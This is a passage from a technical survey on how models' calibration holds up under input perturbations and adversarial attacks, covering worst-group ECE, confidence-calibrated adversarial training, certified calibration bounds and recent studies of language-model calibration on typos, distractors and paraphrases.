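### Lower accuracy can look like better calibration

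A defense can also improve its ECE by making the model less accurate. Suppose an undefended model correctly answers 85% of clean questions and 65% of misspelled ones, and training on noisy text lowers both figures to 62%. If the model then gives every answer 62% confidence, its worst-group ECE is zero, even though it gets more questions wrong in both groups than before.

A less obvious case arises when the defended model loses less accuracy under perturbation only because it had less to lose:

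| | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 85% | 70% |
| Clean confidence | 86% | 71% |
| Perturbed accuracy | 65% | 60% |
| Perturbed confidence | 78% | 67% |
| Overconfidence on perturbed questions | 13 points | 7 points |
| Confidence lost per point of accuracy lost | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The defense nearly halves the overconfidence, but the model's confidence follows its accuracy no better than before. If a stronger perturbation lowered the defended model's accuracy by 20 points as well, and its confidence kept falling at the same rate, the model would also be 13 points overconfident.

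Comparing ECE at equal accuracy loss reveals this. Su and colleagues matched accuracy loss before comparing how far confidence fell on unseen subtypes and under image corruption. For text, the tester measures each model at several perturbation severities, plots ECE against the accuracy lost relative to the clean questions, and compares the two curves at the same loss.

However, matching shouldn't replace the plain comparison. Users make the same typos whichever model they talk to, so a defense that keeps perturbed accuracy at 80% instead of 65% has reduced the problem. Comparing at matched loss hides that improvement, because the tester has to raise the severity until the defended model fails as often as the undefended one. The plain figure measures how well calibrated the model is on users' actual questions, and the matched figure measures how well its confidence responds when it starts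 to fail.

### What to report beside a worst-group ECE

| Figure | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Number of groups, source questions per group and binning rule | Comparing tests with different amounts of noise |
| Average and 95th percentile of the worst-group ECE of a simulated perfect model | Mistaking chance for miscalibration |
| Interval from resampling source questions, for the gap between defended and undefended models | Counting altered copies as new evidence |
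| Mean confidence minus accuracy in the worst group, on questions not used to pick it | Bad luck in the choice of group, and confusing over- with underconfidence |
| Brier score and AUROC in every group, beside those of a constant confidence | Flat, uninformative confidence |
| Accuracy on clean and perturbed questions, for both models | A defense that makes the model worse |
| ECE of both models at the same accuracy loss | A defense that only had less accuracy to lose |

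Defense B's worst-group ECE was 12 points, on distractors, with 1,000 questions in each of four families. Under the same assumptions as before, a perfectly calibrated model's worst family would score about 4 points, so B's error is real. But B would also have ECEs like its 9, 10, 11 and 12 points if it gave every answer the same confidence, about ten points above its usual accuracy. A tester can't tell from the ECEs whether B does this, but an AUROC near 0.5 in every family would show that it does.

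## What changes when an attacker chooses the perturbation?

Worst-group expected calibration error (ECE) is the largest ECE across the perturbation families that the tester chose in advance. An attacker isn't limited to those families and can try many changes to each question separately, keeping the most damaging one.

Suppose a tester alters 1,000 questions in three ways, and each alteration makes the model get a different 100 of them wrong. Each alteration has an error rate of 10%, so the worst group does too. An attacker who picks the alteration separately for each question makes the model get 300 wrong, or 30%. With $\ell_{i,g}$ the penalty on question $i$ under alteration $g$,

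$$\max_g \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_{i,g} \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_g \ell_{i,g}$$

The left side is the worst group and the right side is the *per-example worst case*.

A paragraph has far too many possible typos for an attacker to try them all, so the attacker searches, and the tester reports the worst result the search found. The true worst-case error may be higher, so a weak search can make a defense look stronger than it is. If the tester keeps the most damaging result for each question, a longer or better search can raise the measured error but not lower it.

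An attacker's search also weakens the link between a perturbation's severity and the damage it does. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) describes versions of fog and snow that an attacker can tune against an image classifier. Light, tuned snowflakes exposed more of the classifier's weaknesses than heavy random snowfall.

### Holding out attacks

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) defines the problem with sets. A threat model $N$ gives, for each input $x$, the set $N(x)$ of versions that the attacker may use. The risk of a model $f$ is its average worst loss:

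$$L_N(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{x' \in N(x)} \ell(f(x'), y)\Bigr]$$

The developer prepares for a threat model $S$, but the attacker uses a threat model $T$ that contains all of $S$. A maximum over a larger set can't be smaller, so the risk under $T$ is at least the risk under $S$. A test with held-out attacks measures how much larger the risk under $T$ is.

Kang and colleagues built such a test for images, called ImageNet-UA, with six held-out attacks, including warping, fog and snow. They advise developers not to train on any of them. They used it to test *adversarial training*, the standard defense, which attacks the network throughout training so that it learns to classify the attacked images correctly. The networks below were trained against attacks that change each pixel by at most a fixed amount, on a scale of 0 to 255. A score of 100 means a network does as well under an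 attack as networks trained against that attack.

| Largest change per pixel in training | Clean accuracy | Score on the seen attack | Mean score on six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

A developer who chose the training strength by the seen score would pick 16. That network does worse on the held-out attacks than the one trained at 4, and its accuracy on clean images is nine points lower.

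### Training for low confidence

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, ran the clearest test of a confidence defense on attacks it had not seen. Their method, CCAT, teaches a network to give attacked images low confidence, so that a system can reject them. Each training step works as follows:

1. Leave half of the images in the batch unaltered.
2. For each of the others, search for a change $\delta$, with no pixel changing by more than $\epsilon$, that gives the network the most confidence in a wrong class.
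3. Train the network to match a target $\tilde{y}$ that mixes the true label with a uniform distribution over the $K$ classes:

$$\tilde{y} = \lambda(\delta)\,\text{onehot}(y) + \bigl(1-\lambda(\delta)\bigr)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda(\delta) = \Bigl(1 - \min\bigl(1, \tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\bigr)\Bigr)^{\rho}$$

Here $\text{onehot}(y)$ puts all the probability on the true class, $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel, and $\rho$ controls how fast the target flattens. Stutz and colleagues used $\rho = 10$, which is fast. With ten classes, the targets are:

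| Size of the change, as a share of $\epsilon$ | Target confidence in the true class |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 100% | 10% |

Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to be confident up to the limit $\epsilon$ and sets no target beyond it, so attackers often find failures just past the limit. A uniform prediction can continue indefinitely in every direction, but high confidence in one class can't, because a large enough change reaches images of other classes. CCAT's target is already uniform well before the limit, and little in training pushes the network to become confident again until the input is close to another clean image.

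This is a hypothesis about how networks extrapolate. Stutz and colleagues illustrated it by gradually blending an image of a handwritten 2 into a 7. The CCAT network's confidence fell quickly and stayed low between the two digits, while the adversarially trained network stayed confident throughout.

### The test on unseen attacks

Stutz and colleagues first set a confidence threshold that accepts 99% of the clean images that the network classifies correctly. They chose it using separate clean images and no attacked ones. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the threshold for CCAT was about 0.6.

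They then attacked 1,000 test images. The reported error is the number of images for which an attack found a wrong answer above the threshold, divided by the number for which any version passed the threshold. The competing networks could also reject images. Some attacks were written for this defense and searched for confident wrong answers, because an attack that only changed the answer would often lead to a rejection.

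All the networks in the table trained only on the first attack. CIFAR-10 is the set of tiny photographs from earlier sections.

| Attack and its limit | SVHN, adversarial training | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel value changes by at most 0.03 (seen) | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| Each pixel value changes by at most 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
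| $L_2$: limit on the root of the summed squared changes | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| $L_1$: limit on the sum of the changes | 99.5% | 31.7% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| $L_0$: at most ten pixels change | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |

On SVHN, adversarial training failed almost completely against two of the unseen attacks, while CCAT did better against three of the four unseen attacks than against the one it had trained on. The attacks differ in strength, so this doesn't show that CCAT handles unseen attacks better than familiar ones. Comparing the two defenses under the same attack is fairer, and CCAT did better under every attack on SVHN.

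On CIFAR-10, CCAT was worse than adversarial training on the seen attack and failed on the larger version of it, with an error of 92.4%, but its gains on the other three attacks were still large. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that Stutz and colleagues ran with a much larger network, had a far lower error on the seen attack (43.5%) and did better on the larger version (81.0%). A developer who looked only at the seen attack would have chosen TRADES, even though it did worse than CCAT on the other three attacks, with errors of 70.9%, 96.9% and 36.9%.

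### Counting all the attacks together

Stutz and colleagues scored each image by the most confident wrong answer that any attack produced on it. For the perturbation type seen in training, they ran seven kinds of attack on SVHN with 84 restarts in total, each repeating the search from a different starting point.

| | Best single run | Second best | Third best | All runs, per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
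| Adversarial training | 52.1% | 52.0% | 51.9% | 56.0% |
| CCAT | 23.6% | 13.7% | 13.6% | 39.1% |

The best single attack run found nearly all of the total error for adversarial training but only about three fifths of it for CCAT, where different runs broke different images. Using only the best run would make CCAT's error look 28.5 points lower than that of adversarial training, when the difference in total error is 16.9 points. CCAT is probably harder to search because its confidence is nearly flat around many images, so attacks have little gradient to follow.

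Even 84 runs were not enough. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) trained their own CCAT networks and attacked them by maximizing the confidence of each wrong class in turn, with several step sizes. They report the share of images that the network classifies correctly when clean and for which no attack produces a wrong answer that the network accepts, so a higher share is better.

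| | Original attack, seen size | New attack, seen size | Original attack, larger size | New attack, larger size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 88.5% | 83.2% | 85.3% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | 64.1% | 45.3% | 62.3% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.7% | 27.7% | 38.2% | 8.8% |

The "original attack" here is only one of the seven that Stutz and colleagues used, so it understates how thoroughly they tested their defense. But their full set of attacks gave an error of 53.1% on the larger changes to SVHN images, or a survival rate of roughly 47%, compared with 9.1% under the new attack. The two measures aren't identical, but the difference is too large to be explained by definitions alone.

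The full comparison by Chen and colleagues added another standard set of attacks. On the larger SVHN changes, CCAT scored 5.5% and an adversarially trained network with a confidence threshold scored 11.8%, so CCAT lost its advantage. It kept its advantage on MNIST, where it scored 75.5% and adversarial training scored zero. Chen and colleagues' "unseen" attacks are all larger versions of the training attack, so the re-test doesn't show whether CCAT's errors on the $L_2$, $L_1$ and $L_0$ attacks would stay low under a better search.

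### Low confidence can also be miscalibrated

Error after rejection counts only the wrong answers that pass the confidence threshold. Rejecting an attacked image that the defense would have classified correctly doesn't increase this error, so the measure can't show whether the low confidence is justified.

CCAT's underconfidence on small perturbations does show up in its calibration error. The method trains the network toward 41% confidence on images perturbed by one tenth of the allowed limit. If the network meets that target and still classifies 90% of these images correctly, it is underconfident by 49 points, and its ECE on them is at least 0.49. Despite its name, CCAT aims to make attacked inputs easy to recognize, not to keep confidence matched to accuracy.

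Stutz and colleagues didn't report ECE under attack, but two later results suggest that the underconfidence is real. Chen and colleagues made CCAT reject 99.3% of MNIST test images with changes of at most 0.02 per pixel, when the limit in training was 0.3. In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023) added random noise of 1/255 per pixel to CIFAR-10 images. CCAT rejected 78.6% of the noisy images, while an ordinarily trained network classified 92.4% of them correctly. They don't report CCAT's accuracy on these images, but if it is near 92%, most of the rejections were unnecessary.

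The noise result also affects how to interpret CCAT's error on CIFAR-10-C, the set of corrupted photographs. Stutz and colleagues report 8.5% after rejection, against 12.3% for ordinary training. If CCAT rejects most noisy images, its low error may apply only to the minority it accepted.

Chen and colleagues propose penalizing rejections, with a larger penalty for smaller changes to the image. In the simplest version, rejecting an image counts as an error if the change is below a chosen share of the limit. When only rejections of clean images count as errors, CCAT fails on 54.7% of SVHN images under the seen attack, and adversarial training with a threshold fails on 53.9%. When rejections of images changed by up to 5% of the limit also count, CCAT fails on 100%, while adversarial training stays at 53.9%.

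How much this matters depends on what happens to rejected inputs. If a person reviews them and attacks are rare, an overcautious defense does little harm and may catch manipulation that a calibrated model would miss. But an attacker who wants to disrupt the service can easily exploit a defense that rejects almost any altered input. A developer could also train a separate detector for suspicious inputs and use the model's confidence only to estimate the chance that its answer is right.

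### Attacks on calibration itself

An attacker can also leave every answer unchanged and move only the confidence. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) tested four such attacks on image classifiers. The attacks raise or lower the confidence in either the true class or the predicted one. The table gives the ECE of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, computed with equal numbers of answers per bin, when no pixel changes by more than 2/255.

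| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 9.0% |
| Lower confidence in the true class | 47.2% | 11.6% |
| Lower confidence in the predicted class | 25.2% | 13.5% |
| Raise confidence in the predicted class | 23.7% | 0.9% |
| Raise confidence in the true class | 1.1% | 7.4% |

The first attack does the most harm to the ordinary network because it makes right answers less confident and wrong ones more confident. Accuracy stays the same throughout, so a company that monitored only accuracy wouldn't notice. Adversarial training limits the damage, but the adversarially trained network has a higher ECE on clean images to begin with.

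An attack that raises confidence in the predicted class improves the adversarially trained network's calibration, probably because the network was underconfident. A tester who ran only that attack would conclude that attacks don't harm its calibration, so a test needs both attacks that raise confidence and attacks that lower it. Obadinma and Zhu (2025) found in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* that language models' stated confidence is also vulnerable.

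The worst-case ECE is harder to find than the worst-case Brier score. The Brier score is an average of separate penalties, so an attacker can maximize each one independently. ECE depends on which answers share a bin. Suppose a model gives one right answer and one wrong answer, and the attacker can move each confidence anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The worst Brier score comes from putting the right answer at 0.4 and the wrong one at 0.6. If both fall into a bin that runs from 1/3 to 2/3, the mean confidence and the accuracy are both 0.5, so the ECE is zero. Putting both answers at 0.6 gives an ECE of 0.1. Searching for the worst change to each question separately can therefore miss the worst ECE. Testers should report which score they tried to maximize.

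### Guaranteed bounds

Because a search only finds a lower limit on the worst case, several researchers have tried to prove an upper limit. Emde and colleagues start from *Gaussian smoothing*, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and combines the results. For each input, this method gives a radius $R$ within which no change can alter the answer, along with limits $l_i$ and $u_i$ on the confidence. (The guarantees hold with high probability, since they rest on random samples.) If $c_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the worst Brier score is

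$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[c_i(1-l_i)^2 + (1-c_i)\,u_i^2\Bigr]$$

Every right answer has the lowest confidence it can have, and every wrong answer the highest.

No such formula exists for ECE, because the attacker can also move answers between bins. Emde and colleagues treat the choice of bins and confidences as an optimization problem and solve it approximately. Their solver found higher errors than two simpler methods, but it may still miss the maximum, so it gives an estimate, not a guarantee. On CIFAR-10, for the best smoothed networks trained with ordinary attacks, the estimated worst ECE was 10.9% at a radius of 0.05, 27.8% at 0.2 and 56.4% at 1.0. Further training against attacks on calibration lowered the estimate at 1.0 to 47.1%, but had only marginal effects on ImageNet.

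Limits on a classifier's confidence can also be too loose to be useful. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) computed lower limits on a smoothed classifier's confidence for images with and without attacks on confidence. The uncertainty around the limits was so large that the attacks made little visible difference.

Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, avoid smoothing and bound the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin of an existing classifier. For any change of size up to $R$, their bound on the gap in bin $k$ is

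$$|A_k(\delta) - P_k(\delta)| \;\le\; \widehat{\text{Cal}}_k + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2m_k}} + L_k R$$

where $A_k(\delta)$ and $P_k(\delta)$ are the accuracy and mean confidence after the change. The first term on the right is the gap measured on clean data. The second allows for chance in a bin of $m_k$ images, with $\alpha = 0.05$. The third allows for the change, with $L_k$ the steepest slope of the confidence at any image in the bin. With 200 images in a bin, the second term alone is 9.6 points.

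Two steps in this argument fall short of a proof. The slope at an image is only an estimate of how fast the confidence can change nearby. The second term covers chance variation in sampling, but an attack that flips answers can lower accuracy by much more. Fillioux and colleagues therefore checked the bound with real attacks on 11 sets of medical images. For a ResNet-18, it held in 95% to 99% of bins on data similar to the data used to compute it. On three sets where the test images differed from those data, it held in only 23% to 57% of bins.

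## What has been measured on language models?

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers. Six studies from 2025 and 2026 bear on the same question for language models.

Three of the six studies alter text and measure how calibration changes: Yu and colleagues' French benchmark from October 2026, and Khan and Misri's recalibration study and Delaunay's audit, both from November. The other three use altered text to improve a model's confidence. In *CaliDist*, Jawad and Caragea (2026) lower the confidence in an answer if misleading remarks can shake it. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) ask a question in several wordings and measure how much the answers vary. In *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) train a model to be less certain where its answers are unstable.

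Two of the six tested a correction on types of altered text it was not fitted on, and both fitted it only on clean text. None fitted a method on some perturbation types and measured its calibration error on a held-out type, or tested a text defense against a held-out type of attack. A 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues, which Yu and colleagues cite, may come closer, since it concerns calibration that transfers in the classification of noisy text.

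| Study and method | Fitted on | Tested on | Measure | Result | Test changes new to the method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, one temperature per model | 840 original French questions | 3,360 other questions, heavily altered | ECE, mean of six models | 12.3% to 3.5% | Yes |
| Yu and colleagues, spelling restorer | Nothing, but its rules match the benchmark's alterations | The same altered questions | Accuracy | Up 0.2 to 0.9 points | No |
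| Khan and Misri, confidence map for Laya | Clean text | The same questions in capitals | ECE, mean over question groups | 26.0% to 16.9% (11.6% with a map fitted on capitals) | Yes |
| Khan and Misri, the same for a fine-tuned model | Clean text | The same questions in capitals | ECE, mean over question groups | 20.2% to 16.0% (9.1% with a map fitted on capitals) | Yes |
| Delaunay, no defense | | Typos in 20% of words, smallest model | Accuracy and ECE | Accuracy down 10 points, ECE up 3.0 | No method tested |
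| Jawad and Caragea, scaling by distraction | 200 questions per benchmark, with distractors | 1,000 unaltered questions per benchmark | ECE | 23% to 7% on average | No |
| Cox and colleagues, sampling over paraphrases | Nothing | 1,000 questions per dataset, paraphrased | AUROC, GPT-3.5 on trivia | 0.835 to 0.864 | No |
| Hiremath and Hiremath, training on perturbations | Paraphrases, small edits and searched attacks | The same mixture | Accuracy under perturbation | 61.8% to 73.1% on question answering | No |

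### Temperatures fitted on original French text

Yu and colleagues built 4,200 triplets, each with an original question and two altered versions, from seven kinds of task, including rating reviews, reading comprehension and mathematics. The alterations remove apostrophes in one third of the triplets, remove accents in another third and add keyboard typos in the rest. The table gives results for the 3,360 test triplets. The Brier score is the version that sums over all the answer options.

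| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, high severity | Brier, original | Brier, high | ECE, original | ECE, low | ECE, high | ECE, high, after temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0% | 72.2% | 0.370 | 0.388 | 4.7% | 4.9% | 5.6% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.4% | 77.1% | 0.314 | 0.323 | 6.5% | 5.8% | 6.0% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.7% | 80.0% | 0.276 | 0.289 | 3.8% | 4.2% | 4.6% | 1.5% |
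| Gemma-3-4B | 62.4% | 61.1% | 0.597 | 0.608 | 24.0% | 24.1% | 24.2% | 5.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 75.9% | 74.7% | 0.394 | 0.407 | 16.4% | 16.2% | 16.8% | 6.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.7% | 78.0% | 0.368 | 0.379 | 16.4% | 16.7% | 16.6% | 3.1% |

Accuracy falls and the Brier score worsens for every model as perturbations become more severe. Expected calibration error (ECE) rises with each step in severity for three models and fluctuates for the other three. Keyboard typos reduce accuracy the most, by 0.9 to 4.0 points at high severity.

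The temperatures transferred well because altering the questions added little calibration error. Averaged over the six models, ECE was 12.0% on the original questions and 12.3% on the heavily altered ones. The Gemma models already had large errors on clean text, and a temperature that corrects those errors also works on text with a few missing accents. When Yu and colleagues fitted separate temperatures on the altered questions, the values were close to the original ones.

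Their analysis of changed answers suggests why ECE barely moved. They sorted the questions each model originally got right by the gap in probability between its top two options. Most answers that turned wrong under alteration came from the quarter with the smallest gaps. The models already had little confidence in those answers, so getting them wrong did not make the models much more overconfident.

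These ECE figures pool seven tasks, which hides larger errors. For Qwen3-32B, pooled ECE on the original questions is 3.8%. When ECE is computed separately for each of the 21 combinations of task and alteration type, it averages 9.5% on the same questions and reaches 14.6%. Each combination has only 160 questions, so chance accounts for a good part of the increase. But on reading comprehension the model is right about 95% of the time and has an ECE of 10% or 11%. It can't be overconfident by that much at 95% accuracy, so it must be underconfident there, which offsets overconfidence on other tasks. A single temperature shifts confidence in the same direction on both kinds of task.

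Yu and colleagues also tried repairing the text with the spelling checker LanguageTool before the model reads it. They accepted only three kinds of correction: a restored apostrophe, restored accents, or one letter after the first replaced by a neighbour on the French keyboard. The benchmark makes its typos with the same kind of letter replacement, so the restorer's rules were written for the test, and it would help less with swapped or dropped letters. Its gains in accuracy were small, but restoration followed by the clean-text temperature gave the lowest Brier score for every model at both severities.

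### A confidence map fitted on clean text

Khan and Misri altered four sets of questions in six ways, including adding typos at two rates, cutting each text in half and putting it all in capitals. Of these changes, capitals did the most harm to Laya, lowering its accuracy from 68% to 50% and raising its macro-ECE, which is averaged over groups of questions, from 17.0% to 26.0%.

A histogram map fitted on clean text reduced macro-ECE on the capitals to 16.9%, almost exactly what Laya scored on clean text with no correction. One could not have predicted this from the map's score on clean text. On the full collection of seven question sets, a map of the same kind has a macro-ECE of 0.0% on the answers used to fit it and about 7.6% on clean answers left out of the fitting.

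For Maya-v1, a version of Laya that Khan and Misri fine-tuned, the map fitted on clean text lowered macro-ECE on capitals from 20.2% to 16.0%, while a map fitted on the capitals reached 9.1%. The clean-text map therefore achieved 38% of the available improvement, compared with 63% for Laya. This is probably because Maya-v1 was already well calibrated on clean text, with a macro-ECE of 5.6%, so a map fitted there changes confidence very little, even on capitals. Laya's map corrected a large error on clean text, and much of that error was still present in capitals.

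Khan and Misri also tested a different kind of novelty, questions from a new set. They fitted a temperature for each group of questions on six of their seven question sets and applied it to the seventh, taking each set in turn:

| Test of the per-group temperatures | Laya's macro-ECE | Models improved, of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 14.3% | |
| Random split of all the questions | 7.3% | 31 |
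| A whole question set left out | 9.9% | 21 |

Temperatures fitted with one set left out made ECE worse on that set in two of the seven cases. ECE rose most on a set of questions in 12 languages, from 5.8% to 9.2%. Ten of the 33 models benefited from the temperature correction on a random split but not on questions from a new set. The 33 models are not independent evidence, since 30 are variants that Khan and Misri trained on the same generated data.

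Using one temperature for all of Laya's questions raised pooled ECE to 17.3%, from 7.3% without scaling. The model is overconfident by 22 points on questions with eleven or more options and underconfident by 5 points on those with three to five, and a single temperature can't correct both. In a 2026 study by Teke, cited by Khan and Misri, temperature scaling of a Turkish model lowered a smoothed calibration error on development data but raised it from 2.7% to 4.5% on held-out support questions.

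### Typos without a defense

Delaunay measured how far calibration drifts, without correction, in five open models that, like Laya, return probabilities over listed options. The tests use sentence pairs from e-SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another; misleading pairs from HANS; and invented emergency-room notes. Each text came in five altered versions, three with typos at different rates.

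Typos in 20% of the words caused the clearest damage. On e-SNLI, the smallest model, Tev1-0.8B, lost ten points of accuracy and changed 17% of its answers. Its ECE rose by 3.0 points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 9, so the audit doesn't establish that typos hurt calibration there, but it doesn't rule out a serious rise either.

On clean e-SNLI, the model had 86.3% accuracy, 84.8% mean confidence and an ECE of 3.7%. The typos lowered its accuracy by ten points. If its confidence had not changed, it would have been about 8.5 points overconfident, with an ECE at least that high. Its ECE rose by 3.0 points to about 6.7%, so its mean confidence probably fell by at least two points or so.

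On HANS, typos lowered the same model's accuracy by 13.3 points and raised its ECE by 6.9. But when Delaunay asked for a yes-or-no judgment instead of a choice between options, typos lowered ECE by 1.4 points, again with an interval that includes zero. Misspelling the words probably breaks some of the word overlap that misleads models on HANS, so a perturbation can make a model look better calibrated by accident.

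Adding sentences and stripping punctuation changed expected calibration error (ECE) by no more than five points for any model on any of the three datasets. Larger models were more robust to typos. On the same e-SNLI questions, 8.3% of answers changed for two of them and 5.0% for another.

Delaunay fitted temperatures that worked well on clean text. On HANS, they reduced ECE for Tev1-0.8B from 21.3% to 4.2% on held-out questions. Nobody has applied these temperatures to the misspelled versions in the audit. Doing so would directly test whether the correction still works under a perturbation it was not fitted on, and would need no new answers from the models.

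### Using distraction to set confidence

Jawad and Caragea start from the observation that models are more often wrong on questions where a misleading remark can change their answer. Their method, CaliDist, turns this into a correction:

1. Ask the question and record the answer $\hat y$ and its confidence $p$.
2. Ask again $k$ times, each time with a distractor that points to a different wrong option, such as a claim that Wikipedia gives another answer.
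3. Measure how often the answer changes, weighted by the confidence $p_j$ in each new answer, and how far the average confidence moves:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j:\ \tilde y_j \neq \hat y} p_j, \qquad \delta = \Bigl|\,p - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j} p_j\Bigr|, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1-\mu}{\delta}$$

4. Rescale $\lambda$ to run from 0 to 10 and multiply $p$ by a factor between 0 and 1 that rises with $\lambda$. Two fitted numbers set the shape of the rise.

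Suppose a model gives an answer 95% confidence. After one distractor it keeps its answer at 90%, and after another it switches to a different answer at 80%. Then $\mu$ is 0.40, $\delta$ is 0.10 and $\lambda$ is 6. If it had kept its answer at 94% both times, $\lambda$ would be 100. The ratio $\lambda$ becomes very large when confidence barely changes, so one question with very steady confidence in the fitting data can set the top of the scale and push nearly all the others to the bottom.

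Jawad and Caragea fitted the method on 200 questions per benchmark and tested it on 1,000 others. Across their experiments, the method cut ECE from 23% to 7% on average. The averages below cover seven benchmarks in the first two rows, five in the next two and three in the rest. The range in the last column comes from three styles of distractor.

| Model and confidence | ECE before | Temperature scaling | CaliDist |
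|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, token probability | 15.2% | 7.4% | 4.1% to 4.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, token probability | 26.3% | 24.1% | 3.8% to 5.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, stated | 18.0% | | 9.5% to 10.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, stated | 14.8% | | 6.3% to 8.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, token probability | 20.6% | | 2.8% to 4.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, stated | 11.9% | | 10.9% to 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, token probability | 17.5% | | 4.3% to 5.1% |
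| Gemini 2.0 Flash, stated | 12.7% | | 12.3% to 13.0% |

The gains nearly vanish for the stated confidence of the two commercial models, partly because CaliDist multiplies confidence by a factor below 1 and so can only lower it. On one set of sentence-completion questions, every version of CaliDist left the ECE of Gemini's stated confidence at 22.6%. Gemini's other scores imply that it gets about nine in ten of those questions right, so it can't be overconfident by 22 points. It is probably underconfident, which CaliDist can't fix.

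CaliDist's advantage over temperature scaling is smaller than it looks. On Llama, CaliDist has a much lower ECE but almost the same Brier score (0.180 to 0.181, against 0.182 for temperature scaling). On Qwen, temperature scaling hardly helped, and it left an ECE of 38.8% on a task with two options. A high enough temperature would push every confidence on such a task toward 50%, so the search for the best temperature probably stopped too early.

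CaliDist has one advantage over any single temperature because it adds information about individual answers. With CaliDist, Qwen's AUROC rose by 4 to 10 points on four benchmarks, including from 0.70 to 0.78 on one of them.

CaliDist uses perturbations only as a signal for adjusting the model's confidence on the unaltered question, and the distractors at test time come from the same templates as those used in fitting. Jawad and Caragea also applied the two numbers fitted on one benchmark to another, for example from general sentence pairs to scientific ones, and the result was still better than no correction. This transfer changed the kind of question but not the kind of distractor. To test the method on held-out perturbations, one would fit it on clean questions and then apply it, without refitting, to questions with typos or dropped words.

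### Sampling answers over paraphrases

Cox and colleagues fit nothing at all. They have a model answer several paraphrases of a question, represent each answer by a list of numbers for its meaning, and use the total spread of those lists as a measure of uncertainty. The spread splits into two parts:

$$U_{\text{total}} = U_{\text{within}} + U_{\text{between}}$$

The first part is the average spread among answers to the same wording, and the second is the spread between wordings. A large second part means the model's answer depends on the question's wording.

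The experiment kept the number of answers per question fixed and varied how many wordings of the question those answers came from. The table compares twelve answers to a single wording with two answers to each of six wordings, on two sets of factual questions. Higher AUROC is better.

| Model | TriviaQA, one wording | TriviaQA, six wordings | Natural Questions, one wording | Natural Questions, six wordings |
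|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.835 | 0.864 | 0.692 | 0.720 |
| Llama 2 chat, 7B | 0.792 | 0.836 | 0.681 | 0.731 |
| Llama 2 base, 7B | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.778 | 0.779 |

Using more wordings helped the two chat models but did almost nothing for the base model, which was not trained on human feedback. The chat model was also more sensitive to wording. On TriviaQA, differences between wordings accounted for 38% of the spread in its answers, compared with 34% for the base model. With two wordings and six answers to each, a model that ignored the wording would show about 17% by chance.

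AUROC, which Cox and colleagues call a measure of calibration, only scores the ranking of right and wrong answers. The spread over paraphrases is not a probability, so computing its ECE requires first fitting a map from spread to the chance of being right. They also compared paraphrases with other changes, such as meaningless extra tokens and different system messages, and found that paraphrases helped most. They tested these changes as ways of producing the signal, so the result doesn't show whether spread over paraphrases would still identify wrong answers if the user's question contained typos.

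### Training a model on perturbed questions

Of the six studies, only that of Hiremath and Hiremath changes the language model itself to improve its confidence under perturbation. They define a score for each input $x$,

$$\text{SUA}(x) = S(x) - \lambda H(x)$$

where $S$ is the average distance between the model's answer probabilities on the input and on perturbed copies of it, $H$ is the entropy of its answer probabilities (how evenly they are spread), and $\lambda$ is a weight. A positive score means that the answer is less stable than the model's uncertainty would suggest. Training adds two penalties to the usual loss, one for unstable answers and one for positive scores.

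They perturb training inputs with a mixture of 50% paraphrases, 30% small edits such as synonyms and changes of case, and 20% searched attacks. They test accuracy on the same mixture, so the main result doesn't measure performance on unseen types. Ordinary adversarial training raised accuracy under perturbation on all three tasks, but it also raised ECE on all of them, for example from 14.2% to 15.7% on question answering. The full method lowered ECE on question answering to 5.8%, compared with 7.1% for temperature scaling.

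An ablation on question answering comes closer to a held-out test. Here Hiremath and Hiremath trained on one kind of perturbation and tested accuracy on the whole mixture:

| Perturbations in training | Accuracy on the mixture | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 14.2% |
| Paraphrases only | 70.6% | 6.5% |
| Searched attacks only | 72.4% | 7.1% |
| All three kinds | 73.1% | 5.8% |

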